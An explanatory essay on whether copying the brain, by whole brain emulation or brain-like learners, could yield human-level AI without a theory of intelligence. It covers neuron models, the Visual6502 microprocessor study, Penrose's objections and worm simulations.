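# Copying the brain at scale as a route to human-level AI without a theory of intelligence

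## Neurons, brain models and the two ways to copy a brain

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the intellectual work an ordinary person can. In most attempts to build it, researchers design a learning program, train it, and improve it by trial and error. Another proposal is to reproduce the structure of the human brain, which already has general intelligence, on a large enough computer. The copy would be intelligent because the brain is, even if nobody could explain why.

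The proposal takes two forms, both based on the same biology. In whole brain emulation, scientists map one particular brain in fine detail and run the map as a computer model, which behaves as that brain would. In neuromorphic AI, they build a network with the brain's general architecture and learning rules, without copying any individual brain, and let the network learn from experience as a child does.

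### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides it into three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body (soma) combines them, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the result onward. The axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, the signal crosses a tiny gap chemically. The sending cell releases transmitter molecules, which open channels in the receiving cell and change its voltage.

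At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about –65 millivolts relative to the outside. A signal at an excitatory synapse briefly raises that voltage by about 1 millivolt, and a signal at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. If the voltage climbs 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon without changing shape. One input is far too weak to make a neuron fire, so some 20 to 50 have to arrive close together. Because one spike looks like another, only the number and timing of spikes carry information.

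The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, but both figures are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the neuron count to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five female brains, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. For synapses, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The best count covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, and comes to 164 trillion, or roughly 10,000 for each cortical neuron. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail a brain model needs, which spans many powers of ten.

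Neurons are also mostly quiet. In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, usually taken from patients, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, though some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

Synapses change with use. This plasticity is the basis of learning and memory, and it works on several timescales. A synapse may strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after a burst of activity. Longer-lasting change can depend on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens, and if it fires after, the synapse weakens. Over days or weeks, axons and dendrites grow and retract. A brain model without lasting plasticity could still react and perhaps recall existing memories, but it could not form new ones.

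A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a roundworm with about 300 neurons, after tracing every branch by hand through electron microscope images. A connectome of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, followed nearly forty years later. A connectome shows which cells connect to each other, but much less about the chemistry that sets how strongly and how fast each connection acts. Because it is made from dead tissue, it also shows a changing network at only a single moment.

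### Two models of a neuron

To run a connectome, a modeller needs an equation for each cell. The usual choice for large networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Gerstner and colleagues build up in the section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*:

$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *u* is the neuron's voltage and the left side is its rate of change, scaled by a time constant τ<sub>m</sub> of about 10 milliseconds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward its resting value, more strongly the further away it is. The second term is the input, which is the current *I* arriving through the synapses times the membrane's resistance *R*. The model also includes a rule that when *u* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets *u* to a lower value.

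Suppose the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, the neuron resets to rest after firing, and a steady input would hold the voltage at 15 millivolts above rest. The leak balances the input before the voltage reaches the threshold, so the neuron never fires. If the input doubles, the voltage heads toward 30 millivolts above rest and crosses the threshold after 10 × ln 3, or about 11, milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 90 times a second. A network of such units can use this sharp change in response to compute.

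This is a point neuron. It has no shape, so it doesn't matter where on the cell an input lands. A network of them needs only a wiring list, a strength and a delay for each synapse, and a few constants per cell.

The main alternative goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 modelled the currents that produce the spike. In the form that *Linking cortex and contraction* gives, the equation is

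$$C_m \frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_K n^4 (V - E_K) - g_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - E_{Na}) - g_L (V - E_L)$$

The voltage *V* now depends on three currents besides the input: potassium, sodium and a leak. Each flows through channels with a maximum conductance *g* and pushes the voltage toward that current's balance point *E*. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* determine the share of channels open at each moment, and each follows its own equation, which also depends on the voltage. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, then potassium flows out and lowers it, so the equations produce a spike without a separate rule for the threshold or reset.

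A multi-compartment neuron repeats this calculation for many pieces of the cell, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. It can then reproduce events that a point neuron cannot, such as a local spike in one dendrite that never reaches the cell body. This takes more computation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond, and a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments adds more. Whether intelligence depends on what happens inside dendrites is an open question, and the answer greatly affects how much computation copying a brain would require.

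### Emulation and simulation

A model can match a brain's outputs alone, or it can also produce them through the same internal process. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call the first "simulation" and the second "emulation". In their formal version, a rule *f* determines a system's next state from its current state *x* and the input. A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its own states also change by *f*, give or take a relabelling of the states.

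Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions so well that its text passes for the writer's own. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never wrote down, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Researchers can therefore tell an emulation from a good imitation by testing it outside the material it was fitted to, where an imitation has no information to draw on.

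This definition needs two qualifications. First, an emulation copies a system only down to a chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and processor but not the voltages in its transistors, and a brain emulation would likewise stop somewhere above the atom. Second, the definition cannot require the copy to match the original spike for spike. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until the activity of the copy no longer matches that of the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

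Researchers disagree about how much detail a brain emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a "minimal" emulation to have a complete and verified connectome, neurons with compartments, diverse cell types, interacting chemical modulators, and plasticity that includes the growth and loss of connections. A point-neuron model doesn't qualify, however good its wiring. In an informal poll at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, participants settled on a range from networks of simple spiking neurons, which are less detailed than Zanichelli and colleagues require, to models that include the cell's metabolism.

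### The two forms of the route

To emulate one adult brain, scientists would preserve it, slice it, and image it finely enough to see every synapse. Software would trace the neurons through the images and estimate the properties of each cell and connection. A computer would then run the resulting model, linked to a real or virtual body. If this worked, the model would start up with an adult's language, skills and memories.

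Human-level AI does not require a copy of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, from an "individual" one, which also resembles its original more than it resembles anyone else. A copy that lost its donor's memories and temperament but could reason and learn would still be a human-level AI.

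The second form copies the brain's general design rather than a particular person's brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) proposed giving a network the brain's learning rules and something like a newborn's initial structure, then letting it learn from cameras, microphones and human teachers. Such a network has to be trained, but building it does not require a scan of a complete brain.

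Both differ from mainstream machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Its basic unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function, usually with no spikes and no internal clock. Engineers choose the wiring for performance and set the weights by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the output error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Brains probably do not learn this way. Bostrom thought in 1998 that backpropagation would scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train networks with many billions of weights.

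| | Mainstream machine learning | Emulation of one brain | Brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wiring | Engineers' design | Scan of an adult brain | General plan of the brain at birth |
| Source of connection strengths | Backpropagation on large datasets | Estimates from the scan | Experience, through brain-like plasticity |
| Basic unit | Weighted sum and a simple function | Point neuron or something finer | Simplified neuron |
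| Abilities at first start | None before training | Those of the adult donor | Roughly those of an infant |

The borders between these approaches are blurred. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, described a spectrum that runs from wholly "unnatural" programs, through architectures modelled on the brain, to emulation, which imitates biology most closely. Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits work like networks of spiking neurons, is a separate matter, because either form of copy could run on such chips or on ordinary processors.

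Both forms grew out of estimates of how much computing the brain does. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with robot-vision programs that do a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year later Bostrom used this figure as his low estimate of the computing power a brain-like learner would need. In a 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, he called uploading, the popular name for emulation, an extreme version of the same bottom-up method. In 2007 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop of neuroscientists, computer scientists and others, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom turned its results into the first detailed roadmap for emulation, with separate requirements for scanning, interpreting and running a brain. The field is still tiny, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than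 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of knowledge about the brain. Detail knowledge is knowledge of the parts, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs, how a synapse changes, and what connects to what. Functional understanding is knowledge of why the whole arrangement is intelligent. They hold that an emulation needs complete detail knowledge but rather little functional understanding. Similarly, someone who writes an emulator for an old games console has to know exactly what each processor instruction does, but doesn't need to know how any particular game works or why it is fun. People often object that nobody can build a mind without understanding the mind, but this objection confuses the two kinds of knowledge.

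They give an example from the brain. Suppose synchronized waves of activity bind separate features into a single concept. A modeller who had never heard of this theory, but who modelled the neurons and their connections correctly, would reproduce the waves as well.

The claim that a brain can be copied without a theory of intelligence has limits, as its proponents acknowledge. Researchers need some theory to decide which data are worth collecting, and some understanding of higher-level brain function to tell whether an emulation is working. A model built from coarse units, such as whole brain regions, takes less computing but requires far more insight into what those units do, whereas a model built from molecules requires little insight but an impossible amount of computing.

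The claim that copying the brain requires no theory of intelligence fits the brain-like learner less well. Its builders have no finished brain to copy, so they must choose which learning rules and inborn structures matter, and that choice is already a partial theory of how the brain becomes intelligent. Bostrom asked only for "the basic principles of how the brain works", which is far less than a complete account but still more than knowledge of the parts.

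### Slowdown

A brain model may work and yet run slowly. Slowdown is the number of seconds of computing that one second of brain time takes:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{T_{\text{wall}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

where *T*<sub>wall</sub> is the time on the clock on the wall and *T*<sub>model</sub> is the time that passes inside the model. A slowdown of 1 is real time. At a slowdown of 100, the model needs more than three months to live through one day, and a brain-like learner would need a century for its first year of childhood.

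The figure can fall quickly once people work on it. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) follows one model of the cortex under a square millimetre of brain surface, with roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes, which puts the figure in the hundreds. By 2023, a cluster of specialized chips had brought it down to 0.05, twenty times faster than real time. That patch holds about a millionth of the brain's neurons, and larger models have to move far more spikes between far more processors.

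Senk and colleagues call this ratio the real-time factor, but some authors invert it. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) defines the real-time factor as simulated time divided by clock time, so a value of 0.1 there means a tenfold slowdown.

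## The argument that copying can replace understanding

The speed of a copied brain matters only if the copy works. The argument that it would work has five premises, and people who doubt brain emulation usually doubt the same one.

1. A person's intelligence depends on the physical organisation of the brain.
2. A computer can calculate what that organisation does.
3. The brain has scale separation at some level within researchers' reach, so that a model can describe it at that level and ignore or average the details below.
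4. Researchers can work out how the parts at that level behave, and can record how a real brain arranges them.
5. Somebody can build a computer large enough to run the result.

It follows that a computer running such a copy would be intelligent, even if nobody could say why.

Sandberg and Bostrom list nearly the same assumptions in their roadmap. The premises should be read as allowing a model to omit some detail and get some constants slightly wrong, as long as the errors are too small to destroy the behaviour. Nobody knows how small that is. The argument is attractive because its premises include nothing about learning, memory or reasoning, so somebody with no idea how people reason could still carry out every step.

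The least disputed premise is that intelligence depends on the brain's physical organisation. This premise doesn't require strict physicalism, because on some non-physicalist views an emulation would have a mind too. Whether the emulation would be conscious is a separate question, and Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could do a human job without anyone having settled it. A more practical worry is that intelligence also depends on the body, but an emulation could include the relevant parts of the body with little computing beyond what the brain needs. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, and body chemistry involves some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer.

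### The roadmap's claim about understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom put their claim forward as a hypothesis: to emulate the brain, "we do not need to understand the whole system". Researchers need a database of the brain's low-level parts, together with the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. In symbols, the whole model is a long list of rules of the form

$$x_i(t+1) = f_i\big(x_i(t),\ x_j(t)\ \text{for every } j \text{ in } N_i\big)$$

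Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the state of part *i*, such as the voltage of one neuron. *N<sub>i</sub>* is the list of parts that act on it, taken from the scan. The rule *f<sub>i</sub>* describes how that kind of part responds, and is based mostly on experiments on living cells. The computer applies every rule once, moves the clock forward by a fraction of a millisecond, and starts again. If the premises hold, repeating these steps reproduces everything the brain does, including thinking.

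Understanding a brain would require something shorter than a copy of it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse-engineering a circuit as compressing it faithfully into a description of a few bits that keeps what matters. Storing a simulation of the whole circuit does not count, however well the simulation runs. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, attributes the feeling of understanding to theories small enough for a person to run in their head, such as the Hodgkin-Huxley model with its four variables. Nobody could run a model of 86 billion neurons this way. By this standard, we could have a perfect emulation of the brain and still understand the brain no better than before.

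Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim that emulation needs no understanding, and they admit that most models in computational neuroscience are far simpler than the tissue they represent. The exceptions they name are small networks, such as those that drive the lobster's stomach and make a lamprey swim. Biologists had studied both circuits for decades, so these models are weak evidence that researchers can copy a circuit before they understand it.

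### A microprocessor copied transistor by transistor

A better example is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 stripped the casing from a 6502, photographed the silicon under a light microscope, and used software and human labelling to map every wire and all 3,510 transistors. This wiring diagram is in effect the chip's connectome. The group's simulator uses it to calculate the voltage on each wire and the state of each transistor, and it runs the original Atari games.

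In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a microprocessor works. They studied this copy as neuroscientists study a laboratory animal, treating three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They could record everything, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and destroy any part they liked. They could also check their findings against how the processor is known to work, which electrical engineers learn as students. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). Then it fetches the next instruction.

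One method they tried was lesioning, the classic way to find out what a brain area does. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these helps with an elementary operation, such as adding two digits, that only that game needs at start-up. A neuroscientist with the same result from a brain might mistakenly report a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

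The other methods also found structure, and much of it resembled what neuroscientists find in brains.

| Analysis | Finding on the chip | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Activity against the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in brightness |
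| Joint activity of 64 transistors | Pairs barely correlate, but the group is coordinated | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms, with a spectrum like that of brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past helps predict another's future | In *Pitfall*, no influence from the accumulator (the register for results) on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
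| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that track the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how instructions work |

None of this revealed the processor's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. More data would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They point out that the methods might do better with tasks that isolate a single operation, and that brains differ from processors in many ways. Still, the chip is much easier to study than a brain, because it is smaller and deterministic, and every part of it is open to experiment.

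This is encouraging for the copying argument. People used the wiring diagram to build a working copy, but it did little to help those trying to explain the original. This means someone can finish copying a system when the work of explaining it has barely begun.

The chip was easier to copy than a brain would be, because engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does. Visual6502 had to find out only where the transistors were and how they were connected. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of neurons, which come in hundreds of types and respond partly at random. Jonas and Kording note that biologists cannot yet recover each neuron's input-output function from a scan, including the transmitters and ion channels at its synapses. Finding the *f<sub>i</sub>* in the equation above, which were already known for the chip, is most of the work of copying a brain.

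The chip had other advantages over a brain. Its games are stored on separate cartridges that anyone can read, whereas a brain stores its skills in the same synapses that do the computing. The chip doesn't rewire itself as it runs. It is also digital, so any voltage in a wide range counts as a one, and small errors vanish at every step. The copy still did little more than start the games, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them for long and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

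### Non-computable and quantum accounts of mind

The mathematician Roger Penrose rejects the premise that a computer can calculate what a brain does. He relies partly on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, that any consistent formal system with a moderate amount of number theory leaves some true statement unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences, so a program that proves theorems is one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces how the philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. In their argument, a human mathematician can see that the statement such a program leaves unproved is true, so the mathematician is not that program. They conclude that no program can match the mathematician, since the same reasoning works for every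 program.

The weak point in the Gödel argument is that the mathematician must know the system is consistent, because Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if it is. Nobody could know this about a program as complicated as a whole human brain. The program itself can derive that the statement is true if the system is consistent, so the human and the program are in the same position. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and a faithful copy of one would make them too, so it would not be a consistent system.

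Penrose also needs a place in physics for the non-computable process. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose put it in the gap between quantum and classical physics, where present theory is incomplete. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, locate it in microtubules, protein tubes 25 nanometres wide that help give a cell its shape. On their theory, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, meaning that each is in a combination of two states at once. The superposition grows until it collapses after a time

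$$t = \hbar / E_G$$

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E<sub>G</sub>* measures the gravitational energy between the superposed states. The more matter takes part, the sooner the collapse. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of awareness and to influence whether the neuron fires.

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long they could last in a brain. If a neuron were both firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule ends this for one ion, so with a million ions the superposition lasts about 10<sup>–20</sup> seconds. Tegmark's figure for microtubules was 10<sup>–13</sup> seconds. Neural activity takes a thousandth to a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

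Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs and used a formula that gets the effect of temperature wrong. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) review experiments in which quantum states in microtubules lasted about 10<sup>–8</sup> seconds. One recent version of the theory needs them to last 10<sup>–7</sup> seconds. Ma and Wang also cite a study in which a drug that stabilises microtubules made rats harder to anaesthetise. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, considers such evidence strong enough to support the theory. Ma and Wang are more cautious, because most of the quantum measurements were made outside living brains.

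Even if the quantum theorists are right about microtubules, that would not show that a brain is non-computable, because an ordinary computer can in principle calculate whatever a known quantum process does. The difficulty would be the amount of computing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if each of the brain's 10<sup>16</sup> microtubules held one quantum bit and all of them worked together, no classical computer could ever keep up. If only the microtubules within each cell worked together, the copy would need about 10<sup>11</sup> linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each. To refute the premise itself, Penrose needs new physics that no computer can simulate, and there is no evidence for any.

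Recent mathematics has also weakened the motive for looking for a non-computable process in the brain. Penrose's chief example of what computation cannot supply was mathematical insight. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, following other AI proofs of long-standing conjectures. These proofs do not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, but they show that ordinary digital computers can find very hard proofs. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no insight. They may be right, in which case the proofs would be another example of ability without an explanation anyone can follow.

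A more modest version of the objection, that brains are analog and computers digital, can be answered by comparing digital precision with the noise in the brain. A 16-bit number divides a neuron's range of roughly 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while the background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts. If those steps were still too coarse, the modeller could use more bits.

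### Whether the brain has a level to copy at

Scale separation is easiest to see in systems engineered to have it, such as computers. The electric currents inside a computer are messy, but anyone who knows which voltages count as ones and zeros can predict what the computer will do. Turbulent fluids are the standard counterexample. Small eddies affect large ones, so no level can safely be treated as independent of the level below.

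Brains may be more like the fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. Evolution was also under no pressure to keep levels separate, as a chip designer does with logic and electronics so that other people can work with the logic. Natural selection keeps whatever works, and some quirk of a protein may well have come to play a part in memory or attention. If every level matters, a model at any one of them will be missing causes, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brain emulation would then be infeasible.

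Sensitivity alone, though, does not prove that there is no separation between levels. An extra spike in one neuron is something a neuron-level model can include. The problem for copying would be a detail below the chosen level that changes behaviour systematically and that no average captures. The brain's noise counts in favour of copying. Molecules jostle, and synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, so a brain that relied on the exact position of its molecules could not repeat a thought.

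Engineers routinely simulate even turbulent air by replacing the smallest eddies with an approximate rule. They lose the exact path of the flow but keep useful averages, such as the drag on a wing. A brain emulation could likewise do without the original's exact path, since it only needs to behave as the original might have behaved. However, engineers tune their rule against measurements of real flows, and brain modellers would also have to measure real tissue before they could trust a shortcut.

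This premise depends heavily on the phrase "within researchers' reach". Hardly anyone doubts that a model of every atom would behave like a brain, but no foreseeable computer could run one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest more practical simplifications, such as modelling concentrations instead of individual molecules, or replacing the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals. Both look plausible, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question, seventeen years after the roadmap posed it.

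### Knowing the parts and affording the machine

At present the weakest premise is that researchers can characterise the parts. Small errors can change whether a neuron fires at all. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier has a threshold 20 millivolts above rest, so a steady input that would hold it at 19 millivolts never makes it fire. If the input rises by about a tenth, to 21 millivolts, the neuron reaches threshold every 10 × ln 21, or roughly 30, milliseconds, which is 33 spikes a second. Random errors of this size across thousands of synapses would partly cancel, but if the modeller's rule consistently made inhibitory synapses a tenth too weak, activity across the whole network might grow out of control.

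Scans do not yet provide numbers this accurate, since they show little of the chemistry behind a synapse's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem and that data on wiring and activity from the same individual are extremely rare.

The best reply is that neurons and synapses come in types. If experiments on a few living examples give the rule for each type, and a scan can identify the type of every cell, nobody has to experiment on all 86 billion cells. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn these rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that the rules carry over from flies and fish to mammals. Living neurons also adjust their excitability when they fire too much or too little, so a copy that included this mechanism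 might correct some errors by itself.

The premise about hardware depends on how much detail the copy needs, since more detail requires more computing. The argument does not require real-time speed, which makes the premise easier to meet. A copy that took a month to do an hour of thinking would still be intelligent, though nearly useless.

### The aeroplane analogy

Some critics accept the premises but still think the plan is foolish. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. George Cayley had separated the problem of lift from that of propulsion around 1800, the Wright brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, and airliners today fly without flapping their wings. By analogy, AI researchers should look for the principles of intelligence and leave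 the study of the brain to biologists.

The flight analogy is about which method is best, and it doesn't show that copying is impossible. A machine that fully reproduced a pigeon's muscles, feathers and nerves would fly. Inventors who built flapping-wing machines copied the visible motion without the light, powerful muscle or the fine control behind it, so in the vocabulary of brain modelling their machines were poor simulations.

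Flight may also be an unusually favourable case. Its principles fit into a few equations, and an engineer can test a wing by itself in a wind tunnel. Nobody knows whether intelligence has principles that compact. If it doesn't, searching for them could take a very long time, and copying would look better by comparison. The Wrights also did take one important idea from birds, twisting the wings for balance in a turn. The builders of a brain-like learner similarly aim to borrow a mechanism from the brain without copying every detail.

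The analogy is much stronger as a forecast that human-level AI will come first by some route other than copying the brain. People had aeroplanes long before anyone could have copied a pigeon, and deep learning, which is only loosely inspired by the brain, has already produced systems that do a great deal of intellectual work. But deep learning also counts against the moral that Russell and Norvig draw, because its builders found what works largely without a theory comparable to aerodynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves acknowledge that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear if human-level AI came first by another path.

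### Debugging a failed copy

The first copy of a large brain will probably not work. It might stay silent or have something like a seizure. In a 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested that being able to repair a system is the mark of understanding it. This leads to an objection to copying. A team that doesn't understand the brain can't fix a broken copy, and it can't test changes to 10<sup>14</sup> synapses one at a time.

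Programmers who write emulators for old consoles can find their errors without knowing anything about the games. When a game crashes, they compare the result of each instruction with the real processor's until they find one that differs. Brain modellers could do the same by giving a living neuron and its copy the same input and comparing the outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two more tests. In one, researchers build a small model at the highest possible resolution and simplify it step by step until its behaviour changes, to learn which details they can drop. In the other, they grow an artificial network in software, cut it into virtual slices, and check whether their tracing programs recover the wiring they already know.

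A running copy would also be far easier to examine than a living brain. An experimenter could stop it, replay a second of activity, or transfer one region's activity from a good run into a bad one. Researchers already study artificial neural networks this way. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes their methods, which include patching activity between circuits to find out what causes what, and notes that leaders in the field have compared the field to neuroscience.

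Local comparison works well when the original is still available, but a human brain mostly would not be. The scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destroy the brain, so nobody could take another measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They also warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, because different settings can produce the same activity. Modellers would therefore have to get most of their rules right beforehand, using animals and samples of living tissue.

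Some faults would show up only in the whole copy. If a neuromodulator were missing everywhere, every neuron might pass its own test and the copy still never wake up. To diagnose this, the team would need to know what normal waking and sleeping activity look like and which chemicals produce them. That is knowledge of brain function, but it falls well short of a theory of intelligence. Neurologists recognise and treat seizures without such a theory. So the objection does not defeat the argument, but it does show that the work would be much harder than "no need to understand" suggests.

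### Recognising success without a theory

A project of this kind also needs a way to measure its progress, and Sandberg and Bostrom propose a series of increasingly demanding criteria. The lowest are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them, none of which is yet an emulation. The next is a model that produces activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. The species-generic and individual emulations follow, and then an emulation that can do everything some human job requires.

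The most common test today is to fit a model to part of a recording of neural activity and score how well it predicts the rest. This gives a clear number and needs no theory, but a good score is weak evidence of a good copy. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train neural networks on large amounts of brain data, in the hope that prediction will keep improving with scale. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault publicly disagree about whether such networks will explain how the brain works. The networks are not emulations, since nobody builds them part by part from a scan, so they can score well when their internal workings differ from the brain's. Even a perfect copy could score badly, because its chaotic activity would soon diverge from the recording.

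Interventions are more revealing. An experimenter can silence a neuron in an animal, silence its counterpart in the model, and see whether the animal and the model change in the same way. A model that has only learned to match recordings won't necessarily pass this test. Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to combine such interventions with tests of behaviour in a body, and say the field has no standard criteria yet.

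In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a test of behaviour called the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The embodied version extends the comparison to skilled action in the physical world. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees as well as a real squirrel does. This suits the copying route because the test sets a standard for each species, and researchers can start with simple ones. It also covers abilities that conversation doesn't test.

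The test measures only outward behaviour, so a system could pass it without being a copy of a brain. This is a defect for somebody who wants a particular person's mind to continue, because they need proof that the copy's internal workings match the original's. Human-level AI only has to be able to do the work, and employers and examiners already judge that ability in people without a theory of intelligence.

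A good copy could still fail a behavioural test at first, because the spinal cord learns and stores part of a person's control over their body. A copied brain attached to a generic spinal cord might have to relearn how to move, which Sandberg and Bostrom compare to rehabilitation after an injury. They expect the simulated body to be practically paralysed for months of brain time. If the simulation ran 100 times slower than real time, three months of brain time would take 25 years.

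## Whether a wiring diagram yields behaviour: evidence from small brains

The copying argument can be tested before anyone scans a human brain. If recorded wiring plus simple rules for the parts is enough to reproduce function, it should already work for the few small animals whose nervous systems biologists have mapped completely. The results are mixed. A very crude model of the fruit fly's brain reproduces several reflexes correctly, but no one has built a convincing digital worm in the four decades since the first worm connectome.

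### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose connectome was the first to be mapped, is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It explores, feeds in groups and can learn to associate a smell with an experience. Biologists have now mapped the wiring of about ten individuals. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes two attempts to simulate a working worm from this wiring. In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project combined the wiring with models of ion channels and body mechanics. BAAIWorm, a newer model by Chinese researchers, added a closed loop, in which the simulated worm's movements change what it senses next. Schons calls both remarkable given their small budgets, but describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

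Money is only part of the explanation, because the wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how a signal spreads. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed this by direct measurement in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. They used a laser to stimulate one neuron at a time, for half a second or less, and watched the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

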